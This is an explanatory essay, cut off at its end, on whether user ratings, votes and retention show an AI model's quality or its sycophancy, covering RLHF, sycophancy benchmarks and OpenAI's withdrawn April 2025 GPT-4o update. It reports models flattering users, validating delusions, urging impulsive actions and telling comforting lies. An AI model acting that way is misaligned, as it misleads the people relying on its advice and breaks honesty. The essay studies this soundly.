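# User Preference as Evidence of an AI Model's Quality, and as a Sign of Manipulation

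## How user preference is collected and why its meaning is disputed

User preference is one of the main kinds of evidence developers use to judge AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many requests have no reference answer to check a response against, so developers record which answers users rate highly, which of two they choose, and whether they come back. Critics see the same approval as a possible sign of sycophancy, because people often like answers that agree with them.

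Suppose a user pastes in a plan for a meal-kit company. Under the plan, the company would spend $60 on advertising for each new customer and earn $40 before that customer cancels. The assistant offers two answers side by side. In the first, it praises the branding and the founder's energy and suggests a launch date. In the second, it points out that the company would lose $20 on every customer. The user votes for the first answer.

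The developer's log records the same vote whatever the user's reason for it and however weak the preference. The praise may have been the better answer, because the user already knew about the $20, had a fix in hand, and wanted help with the pitch. The user may have found the praise more pleasant while knowing that the criticism was more useful. Or the user may have taken the praise for an assessment and now believe that the plan is sound. The vote may also express hardly any preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

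### The signals

A preference signal is any record of what users like. Common signals differ in who judges, when they judge, and what they can see.

| Signal | Who judges | When | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The user who asked | Just after an answer | That answer, with nothing beside it |
| Vote between two answers | The user who asked | Usually before acting on either | Both answers |
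| Paid comparison | A contractor | Later, as a work task | Instructions, the prompt or conversation, two or more answers |
| Satisfaction survey | A user or study participant | After a session or task | Whatever they remember of it |
| Retention | Users, by returning or staying away | Days to months later | Their experience so far, including any results |
| A/B test | Two random groups of users | Often over about a week | Only their own group's version |

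Few users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even though it is easy to do. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of a chat tool for programmers produced about 36,000 turns in nine weeks and rated roughly 200 of them, or 0.6%. The missing ratings are probably not random. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found that people readily used thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers, but that some who saw a potentially harmful answer looked for another way to give feedback, especially if they thought the thumbs were just a vote. A low count of thumbs-down may therefore understate the failures that matter most.

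Ratings are hard to compare because one person's four stars is another's three. Votes between two answers avoid this problem, which is why Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose them in *Chatbot Arena*, their description of the public website now called Arena. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the names, and only votes cast before then count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote but doesn't prevent flattery, which is in the text of the answer. Developers also collect such votes in their own products. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes ChatGPT showing a user two replies and asking which is better.

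In an A/B test, a developer gives two randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a model and compares signals of how they respond. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns among the signals OpenAI looks at. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about Meta's tests of the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically gave each version 10% of traffic for seven days and measured two quantities: breadth, the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all, and depth, the amount of engagement among those who did. Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after launch raised both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit such a difference to the model, but it does not show whether people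 talked more because the characters had become better company or because they had become harder to stop using.

Retention can reflect how an assistant's advice turned out, which quicker signals such as votes usually can't. The meal-kit founder votes before spending any money, but decides whether to come back to the assistant after the advertising bill has arrived. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down time spent and treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign that the product is useful. But people also return out of habit or for company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, citing the New York Times, says that return rates had been higher with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days as too sycophantic.

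Surveys let a developer ask about something specific, such as reliability, but respondents' own mistakes can affect their answers. One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) brought a wrong theory about a machine-learning problem to a chatbot that the researchers had made less sycophantic. The chatbot contradicted the theory, but the participant kept believing it and later rated the chatbot low on reliability.

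### Stated and revealed preference

Economists separate stated preference, which is what people say they like when asked, from revealed preference, which an observer infers from what they choose or do. Surveys and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings measure stated preference, and retention measures revealed preference. A vote between two answers is harder to classify because it looks like a choice, but the voter gives up nothing to make it and doesn't have to use the winning answer.

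Two experiments gave people something closer to a real choice, and their results differ. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) asked participants to rate a chatbot and choose whether to keep it or switch to another for a future task, then honored that choice for some of them. If anything, participants disliked the version made more sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected if people had no preference.

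The settings may explain part of the gap, since choosing help for a task is different from choosing someone to talk to. The reasons people gave in the conversation study are more informative. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So even a choice between chatbots shows only that a person wants something, and a developer who treats it as a judgment of the advice is making an assumption.

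### The person who asked and the person who is paid

A contractor who compares the same two answers doesn't share the founder's hopes for the meal-kit company, and may find it easier to prefer the criticism. The contractor also knows less than the founder and may not know, for example, whether the founder had already spotted the problem.

Much of the early preference data came from contractors. OpenAI hired about 40 of them for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which set the pattern for later assistants. It screened them, gave them detailed instructions, and asked them to infer what whoever wrote each prompt had wanted. The paper acknowledges that they could infer wrongly, since "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts". Contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Meta's annotators see the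 character's description and the conversation so far, and rank replies by how engaging they are. Nie and colleagues made these paid rankings their main training signal because they found behavior logged from real users noisy even after heavy filtering.

The purpose of a rater's judgment is itself unsettled. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule any rating they dislike. Raters may supply evidence about some fact, such as whether an answer is true or whether the community would find it offensive. Or they may hold some authority as a representative sample of the public, whose choice counts because of who they are. A vote for the meal-kit praise can be mistaken if raters supply evidence, but if they hold authority it is closer to a ballot,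 and there need be no correct answer.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether a rating records a preference at all. People asked for an opinion often form one on the spot. Raters also interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and all three can be consistent in their ratings. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that many comparisons rest on stable preferences, particularly those between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer. The meal-kit pair is a harder case, because a rater who thinks "helpful" means "encouraging" and one who thinks it means "informative" will vote in opposite directions even if they agree on how encouraging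 and informative each answer is.

### How votes become a score

Arena and most reward models turn comparisons into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired contests. Each contestant has a strength, and its chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) sets it out:

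P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If model A wins 75 of 100 votes against model B, strengths of 3 for A and 1 for B fit the result, since 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If B then wins 60 of 100 votes against model C, C's strength must be about 0.67, since 1/(1 + 0.67) = 0.60. These strengths can be used to predict that A would win 3/(3 + 0.67), or about 82%, of votes against C, even though nobody has compared the two. With many models and noisy votes, no set of strengths fits every result exactly, so a program finds the set that makes the actual votes most probable. Leaderboards usually use the logarithms of the strengths, so that a fixed gap in score always means the same odds of winning.

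Giving each model a single score is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied, probably because voters comparing near-copies focus on the few differences between them. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. A more basic problem is that the score counts wins but not the reasons for them, so a model that wins 75% of its votes by being right gets the same score as one that wins 75% by being charming.

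### How votes enter training

A reward model applies the same arithmetic to single answers, so that a computer can predict which answer people would prefer. The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In OpenAI's 2022 version it ran roughly as follows:

1. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.
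2. A language model, altered to output a single number in place of text, learned to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number. The gap between two numbers stands for the logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer.
3. The assistant wrote answers to further prompts, and the reward model scored them with no person involved.
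4. A training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

If raters had favored praise three to one in cases like the meal-kit plan, the reward model would score praise about 1.1 higher, including for plans that no rater ever read. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons.

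Reward models can predict votes very well in aggregate. Arena trained one on votes up to the end of April 2026, then used its votes to rank models released later. That ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. The correlation measures how well the reward model predicts what people will choose, and it would be just as high if they chose badly.

User preference is only one input to current training. OpenAI says its reward signals include correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and conformity with its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave. Programs can check some work directly, for example by running tests on code. Developers also use AI feedback, in which one model grades another's answers against written principles. Anthropic introduced this technique in 2022 as constitutional AI. The balance among these inputs affects how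 much voters' preference for praise shapes the finished assistant.

### Sycophancy and manipulation

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment, so agreeing with a sound plan does not qualify. When preference data shows that users favor agreement, they may simply like being told, correctly, that they are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, though there were many ties and the largest margins were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. Praise raises a further problem because someone has to decide how much a piece of work deserves. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) calls that judgment inherently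 normative and notes that standards vary across cultures and settings.

Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs, choices or preferences that bypasses or exploits their judgment, though philosophers disagree about its boundaries. Some users conflate it with sycophancy; one user in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) complains of "sycophantic manipulation". But either can occur alone. An assistant that calls a mediocre birthday poem wonderful flatters its author, who may discount the compliment and still want what they wanted before. An assistant that invents a deadline to frighten someone into buying a subscription manipulates them without flattering them.

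Flattery and manipulation overlap when the flattery exploits a weakness. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring answers to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators", which is close to a definition of manipulation. If the founder believes the meal-kit praise because they badly want it to be true, and stops checking the figures, the answer has both flattered and manipulated them. The vote alone cannot show that this happened, and manipulation would still have been possible if the vote had gone to the blunt answer.

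People take four positions on what user votes are worth as evidence. Some think users are the best judges of what serves them, so their approval is strong evidence of quality. Others accept approval as evidence only under certain conditions, such as when the user can check the answer and would still endorse it on reflection. A third group objects to relying on any preference signal that developers also train on, because training favors whatever wins approval, deserved or not. A fourth group would judge answers by standards that do not depend on whether anyone was pleased, such as accuracy or results.

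Those who treat user preference as evidence of a model's quality and those who treat it as a sign of manipulation disagree about three things. The first is whether users can tell a better answer from a more agreeable one. The second is whether users still approve of an answer after they have seen the consequences of following it. The third is whether anyone can tell a preference that a model has manipulated from one that changed in the ordinary way.

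## The circular definition of helpfulness and sycophancy

Evidence cannot settle those disagreements if one side's definitions already contain the answer. Suppose a developer defines a helpful answer as one that users prefer. The definition is convenient, because it needs no experts and turns helpfulness into something a log can record. It also leads to a strange conclusion:

1. One answer is more helpful than another exactly when users prefer it.
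2. An answer is sycophantic only if users prefer it to a more helpful one.
3. By premise 1, users never prefer an answer to a more helpful one.
4. So no answer is sycophantic.

The founder of the meal-kit company voted for the praise, so under this definition the praise was the more helpful answer. It would still count as more helpful if it had bankrupted the company. Few people would explicitly defend premise 1, but a team that measures only its win rate and reports it as "helpfulness" has adopted it in practice.

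A critic of user preference can go wrong in the opposite direction:

1. Approval is evidence of an answer's quality only if flattery did not produce it.
2. Whenever users approve of an answer that the critic considers poor, flattery produced the approval.
3. So approval never counts against the critic's low opinion of an answer.

When the critic already thinks an answer is good, a user's approval at most confirms that judgment. The critic therefore can't learn anything about quality from users' votes. If a founder had a fix for the $20 loss and wanted help with the pitch, the critic would still count them as a victim of flattery.

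Both claims are untestable because the only evidence is the vote, and each side interprets it in a way that fits any result. The defender has no measure of helpfulness apart from approval, while the critic measures flattery only by approval combined with their own dislike of the answer. Georgetown Law's definition of sycophancy avoids this circularity by contrasting answers that look preferable with "actually improving the responses", which assumes that improvement is more than approval. However, the definition leaves open how anyone would recognize an improvement.

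### Checking one measure against another

Psychologists met the same problem when they wrote tests for attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. A researcher who defines anxiety as the score on a particular test can never be wrong about it, but has learned nothing about anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that researchers state what else should be true if the test measures anxiety, and then check whether it is. In their example, students with high scores should strike their fraternity brothers as tense, and patients diagnosed with anxiety should score higher than people without a diagnosis. Scores should have little to do with social class or career aims, since otherwise the test might be measuring ambition.

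A check on a test is useful only if it doesn't share the test's faults. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to success on varied predictions than on similar ones. For an AI assistant, a thumbs-up, a vote for its answer and a return visit support one another less than they seem to, since a flattering answer could produce all three.

The check doesn't have to be perfect, or even better than the original measure at first. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because it roughly agreed with touch, but also because different observers got similar readings from it and it gave more consistent melting points. After that, they trusted the thermometer even when it disagreed with touch. User approval could play the same role as touch. A measure of quality that bore no relation to what users liked would be suspect, but a good one could still be grounds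 for overruling users in particular cases.

A critic's judgment needs checking as well. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which is hardly better evidence than a test score. They argue that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". A vote for the response praising the meal-kit plan may be good evidence that the founder liked its tone but poor evidence that the plan is sound.

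An independent check makes the critic's claim testable. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper by Meta researchers, labels users' claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then compares how far the preferred and rejected answers validated them. If flattery explains approval, the preferred answer should be the more validating one even where the user is wrong. In Chatbot Arena votes on invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters, the share of preferred answers that were more validating than the rejected ones exceeded the share that were less validating by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a set of judgments by annotators in five countries, the difference was -2.3 points. The critic's explanation therefore fits the Arena votes on these claims but not the Community Alignment judgments. The labels are also open to challenge because a language model assigned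 them, although its judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the human majority on 275 of 299 test items.

### Five independent criteria

Researchers and developers have used at least five criteria that don't depend on whether the user was pleased. The most obvious is factual truth, which assumes that a question has an answer and that someone other than the user can find it. If the founder writes that the company makes money on every customer and the assistant agrees, someone else can check the arithmetic and find that both are wrong. An assistant may repeat a mistake out of ignorance rather than to please the user, so *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) analyzes only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral. Factual truth is a less useful test when an answer misleads by omission. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks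 for an opinion on a haiku. The assistant praises its mood and choice of details without saying anything false, but OpenAI marks the answer as a violation because it doesn't mention that the poem departs from the traditional 5-7-5 pattern.

Task outcomes can expose an omission if it has consequences. A founder who trusts the praise and buys 1,000 customers, for example, will spend $60,000 and take in $40,000. To use outcomes as evidence, people must agree on the goal, observe the result, and have reason to think that the answer caused it. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar check on mental tests. If coaching raises pupils' scores but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Similarly, training that raised approval without improving what users got done would count against approval as a measure of quality. But a bad answer can also be followed by a good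 outcome. In another example from the *Model Spec*, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the assistant says it is sure she will. OpenAI treats this as a lie told to reduce his anxiety. If she does forgive him, the answer will look like good advice even though the assistant had no basis for it.

A researcher can sometimes test for sycophancy without knowing the facts or the results by asking the same question twice and changing only the user's stated opinion. This assumes that the opinion gives no good reason for a different answer. An assistant fails if it calls the meal-kit plan promising when the founder is hopeful and doomed when the founder is doubtful, even if nobody knows which verdict was right. But an assistant can pass the test by praising every plan, whatever the founder thinks of it.

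People with no stake in the answer may notice such indiscriminate praise, provided they know enough about the situation and don't have a taste for flattery themselves. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. A case from *ELEPHANT*, a set of tests for sycophancy, shows how outsiders can help. A Reddit user had been asking someone out for almost two months while she kept dodging the question. Other Reddit users told the poster to take this as a no, whereas a Llama model replied that "it's natural to develop feelings". Outsiders are less reliable when they apply customs that don't fit the situation. They might tell an adult who gives half their salary to their parents to stop, even if everyone in the family considers this ordinary.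 Outsiders can also favor validation themselves. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found a slightly larger lean toward validating answers among paid workers who chose as if they had written the requests (10.6 points) than among Arena's real users (8.6 points).

Reflective endorsement, which is approval that a person would keep after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over, lets the user decide. It can distinguish a founder who already knew about the $20 loss from one who learns of it and withdraws the vote. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes users who became demotivated and doubted their work once they realized that flattery had built up their confidence. How often people regret agreeable advice is an empirical question, but the criterion also assumes that reflection will correct a mistake and not repeat it. The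 Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted New York Times investigation, describes people who emailed OpenAI's chief executive to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. They had thought about the conversations enough to write to him and were still impressed, and further reflection with the same chatbot might only have impressed them more.

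### What the published definitions measure

Cronbach and Meehl warn that if one researcher uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can persuade one that a test works and the other that it doesn't. Research on sycophancy has this problem. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects descriptions of sycophancy, including one from 2021 by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Hers is about making people happy in the short term regardless of long-term consequences, so we would judge by outcomes whether it applies. A popular later description, from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, is about matching users' beliefs at the expense of truth. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) counted five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticized researchers for not checking them against what people perceive as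 sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues use truth as the standard for identifying sycophancy. They take prompts in which the user states or implies something false, score each answer from 0 to 1 for how strongly it endorses the user's stance, and define a model's sycophancy as the average score. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so the only independent check is the judgment of which stances are false. This precise definition allows them to prove a theorem about how training amplifies sycophancy. They acknowledge that other researchers use the word more broadly, for example for undeserved praise of a piece of work.

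*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers everyday advice, where there is often no fact to check. It defines sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image of themselves that people want others to accept. In most of its tests, "excessive" means more often than people do it. On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models validated the user in 72% of answers on average, while human respondents did so in 22%. This 50-point gap measures excess only if the human rate is right. Someone who asks how to make friends after having a baby may reasonably want more warmth than a brisk suggestion to join a parents' group. Cheng and colleagues accept that affirmation can be helpful in such cases and leave the choice of baseline to the reader.

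They also devised a test that relies less on human norms. They took 1,591 posts about conflicts in which Reddit users had sided with the author, and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other person's point of view. A model that judges by any consistent standard should side with only one of the two people. On average, the models told both people they were not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts, ranging from 15% for Claude and Gemini to 68% for a small Llama model.

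Comparisons of this kind can mistake learning for flattery, because a user's opinion may be evidence. If an experienced caterer believes in the meal-kit plan, a sensible adviser should become a little more confident in it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) therefore asks a model for the same probability with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party's opinion, and with that opinion attributed to the user. Suppose a model gives the plan a 33% chance of success, 40% when a third party believes in it, and 60% when the user does. The rise from 33% to 40% may be a reasonable response to evidence. The rise from 40% to 60% is harder to justify because only the person holding the opinion has changed, although a user may know more about their own plan than a third party does.

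In one set of measurements, GPT-4o mini moved toward the user's opinion by 0.40 on the log-odds scale, but it also moved 0.32 toward a third party's. The smallest Llama model moved by 1.16, and practically all of that shift depended on the opinion being the user's. Comparing only the answers with and without the user's opinion would have made both shifts look like sycophancy.

Atwell and colleagues also compare a model's conclusion with the one its own estimates imply under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

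P(success given evidence) = P(evidence given success) × P(success) / P(evidence)

Suppose a model assigns a plan a 20% chance of success, and assigns a long waiting list a 60% chance if the plan will succeed and a 30% chance if it won't. A long waiting list should then raise the model's estimate of success to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.24), or 33%. Sycophancy usually made errors worse in models that already overreacted to evidence. In models that underreacted, it often moved the estimate closer to the correct figure by accident.

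*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) combines three conditions in its rule for identifying sycophancy. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the answer must shift toward it; and the shift must damage the answer's "epistemic integrity", for instance by leaving a false premise unexamined or omitting a needed correction. Agreement alone isn't enough. Neither is a change of mind alone, which may be a response to better evidence, or an error alone, which may have nothing to do with the user. The rule gives annotators specific things to look for, but someone still has to decide which corrections were needed.

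These definitions give different verdicts on the answer that praised the meal-kit plan and left out the loss.

| Definition | What decides | Was the praise sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Whether the user's stance is false | Yes, if the founder implied that the plan was sound and the answer endorsed this |
| Cheng and colleagues | How often people respond in the same way | One answer can't show it; the model is sycophantic if it praises such plans more often than people do |
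| Atwell and colleagues | Whether the user's opinion moves the model more than a stranger's | Only if the model would have been less confident had a stranger believed in the plan |
| Li and colleagues | Whether moving toward the user damaged the answer | Yes, if the founder needed to hear about the loss |

The measures also rank models differently. Cheng and colleagues found high rates of sycophancy in GPT-4o and the lowest in Gemini, the reverse of an earlier ranking based on explicit agreement with users' beliefs. When two tests of supposedly the same attribute give conflicting results, either test may be flawed, or they may be measuring two different attributes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* takes the last view and separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. A developer's report that a new model is "less sycophantic" therefore means little unless the developer names the measure.

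### Advice on which informed people disagree

All of these definitions have trouble with questions such as whether a woman should cut off contact with her father. Even if the facts she reports are true, they don't settle what she should do, and people who know the whole story may disagree about which outcome would be good. Under the two-sided test from *ELEPHANT*, an assistant that tells both daughter and father that they are right seems to be pleasing whoever is asking, but the paper used only conflicts in which Reddit users had picked a clear side. If both people have behaved reasonably, an assistant that says so to each of them is being consistent.

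Atwell and colleagues designed their measures to work without a correct answer and tried them on moral judgments. Bayes' rule can show that a set of beliefs is consistent, but an assistant that starts from prejudiced assumptions about fathers could easily pass this test.

Someone can still check the advice by verifying its factual claims and by asking the same question again with the daughter leaning the other way. She can also hear the best case for the choice she didn't make and see whether she still approves of the answer. For subjective questions, the *Model Spec* allows the assistant to state its interpretation and assumptions and asks for a thoughtful rationale, which would give her something to examine. If the answer passes all these checks, a critic who still calls it flattery is relying on their own opinion of what she should do. Her approval would then show that the advice suited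 her, but not that another person should have received it.

Existing votes can't supply the missing standard. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that, on contested moral and interpersonal claims, people preferred the more validating answers by 19.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.3 points in Community Alignment. The Arena voters may have been flattered, or they may have wanted support for reasonable choices.

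### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between conflicting measures while preparing an update to GPT-4o for ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that these changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

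Before launch, automated evaluations were generally positive, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for it either. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' unease, but launched it because users had responded well.

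OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI reported that, besides flattering people, the update had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

If "helpful" meant "preferred", the A/B tests would have justified the launch. OpenAI could call it "the wrong call" because it had a written standard that did not depend on approval. The version of the *Model Spec* dated April 11, two weeks before the launch, told the assistant to give constructive feedback and not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. It also told the assistant not to change its stance solely to agree with the user, which can be tested by asking the same question twice with a different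 stated opinion. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, also describes the behavior as prohibited by the Model Spec. The date matters because a standard written after the complaints could have been a rationalization of them. The Model Spec is still OpenAI's own view of good behavior, so breaking it shows that the update was not what OpenAI had said it wanted. Whether users would have been better off with the model is a separate question, and the reports of anger and impulsive actions are more direct evidence about that.

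OpenAI gave two explanations within a week, based on different criteria. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to reflective endorsement, though a user can stay satisfied for months without learning that some advice was bad. In its fuller account of May 2, OpenAI said that its tests had failed to catch behavior the Model Spec discourages. The first explanation implies that OpenAI could fix the problem by measuring approval over a longer period, while the second implies that it would have to reject a sycophantic model even if users still liked it.

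The complaints after launch were also preference evidence, and OpenAI thanked the people who made them. A defender of user preference can fairly say that the public noticed what the company's tests had missed. But the A/B tests and the complaints pointed in opposite directions, and the rule "do what users prefer" gives no way to choose between them. Some users also like sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* found positive feelings about it in about 10% of the discussions it examined. The complaints carried more weight than a count of unhappy users would have, because users gave a reason that OpenAI could check against its own rules.

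The A/B tests may also have been partly right. Lambert suggests that the update may have been a far better assistant in most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that the company had not focused much on this use. An average over all conversations could rise while the answers to these users got worse.

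OpenAI has since promised to block launches when testers' judgments or other indirect evidence warrant it, even if A/B tests look good. The change would have helped in April, but a company that always let an uneasy tester overrule users would be in the critic's position, where no user vote could change its mind. The testers' record also needs checking, which OpenAI could do by writing down their warnings before each launch and comparing them with what happens afterward, including launches where they were uneasy and nothing went wrong.

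## The case for trusting user preference

A developer that overrules its users needs a reason to think it knows better than they do what serves them. Economists have long been reluctant to assume that anyone knows this better than consumers themselves. Under the principle of consumer sovereignty, people's own choices determine what is good for them, and a producer or official who disagrees has no special authority to correct them. If the principle is applied to AI assistants, a user's approval is strong evidence of an answer's quality, meaning how well it serves the user's own aims.

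Users know things about their own aims that nobody else does. The founder of the meal-kit company knows how much of their savings is at stake and whether they need an assessment tonight or a pitch for tomorrow morning, while a tester at the model's developer sees only the prompt.

Votes also cover tasks that no test covers. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) let people talk to chatbots about whatever they liked. Most wanted information, about a tenth wanted personal advice, and the conversations covered 41 subject areas, including health, sports and cooking. These users ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first among 28 models, but it ranked 13th on HELM, a collection of standard technical tests. Petrova and colleagues think the tests miss much of what people value in a conversation. Users could also produce this gap by putting too much weight on a pleasant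 manner, so it shows only that the two rankings measure different things.

Whoever corrects the votes must decide whose taste to use instead. In the same study, a model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A young product team that trusted its own reactions could easily have overruled the older group without noticing. Developers also have their own interests, such as limiting the cost of running long answers.

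User preference can be good evidence even when individual users are sometimes wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they largely cancel out over thousands of votes, whereas a single product team's blind spot affects every decision it makes. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that most users share. If nearly everyone overrates flattery, collecting more votes makes the result more precise without correcting the bias.

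### The inner rational agent

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people have a set of true preferences that could be used to correct their choices. Behavioral economists have shown that people's choices shift with details that seem irrelevant. Many of them treat these shifts as mistakes and try to work out what a person would have chosen after reasoning perfectly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that economists who do this assume each person has an "inner rational agent" with stable, consistent preferences that economists can recover, inside a faulty psychological shell that is inattentive and easily tempted. They see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

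In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given a mug and asked whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. In another experiment, workers ordered a snack for delivery a week later. They chose unhealthy snacks more often if they ordered in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Hunger draws attention to how filling a snack is, so its presence or absence explains both sets of orders. Calling one set the workers' true preference and the other a bias adds nothing to the explanation.

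Votes on chatbots may work in the same way. The founder might vote for praise at the end of a discouraging day and for criticism the next morning. A developer that counts only the morning vote is choosing the mood it approves of, and would struggle to show that this vote reflects what the founder really wanted.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When several suppliers sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, households often fail to pick the cheapest. It is reasonable to assume that they would rather pay less, so price gives an objective ranking of the options. A user who prefers an answer because of a wrong sum resembles these households, while a user who prefers a warm answer to a blunt one is more like the students with the mugs.

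Sugden proposes that economists value a person's opportunity to choose instead of ranking outcomes by how good they are for that person. Under his criterion, people are better off when they gain options and lose none. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You can want a larger pension without knowing whether, at 75, you will spend it on a cruise or leave it to a home for stray dogs. By this standard, a developer makes its users better off if it adds a blunt assistant and keeps the encouraging one, but the criterion doesn't determine whether replacing one with the other makes them better off.

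Sugden's argument supports only part of the case for trusting user preference, because it defends people's freedom to choose without treating their choices as evidence of quality. It gives a developer a reason to let the founder keep the encouraging assistant. It doesn't show that the assistant's advice is good, or that the founder's vote should help train an assistant for everyone else. Training on pooled votes could even reduce users' opportunity to choose, if it made every assistant encouraging.

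*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) agrees that most attempts to correct people's choices fail, but argues that one succeeds. In Thoma's view, people begin with desires about features of things, such as wanting a snack to be tasty, healthy and cheap. They form a preference between two particular snacks only when they have to choose, and they can get this step wrong by their own standards. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth might pass over a mince pie because she doesn't know it contains no meat. Someone who disregards that choice still respects what she wants and corrects only her belief about how to get it.

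Thoma therefore defends a method devised by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which has two steps:

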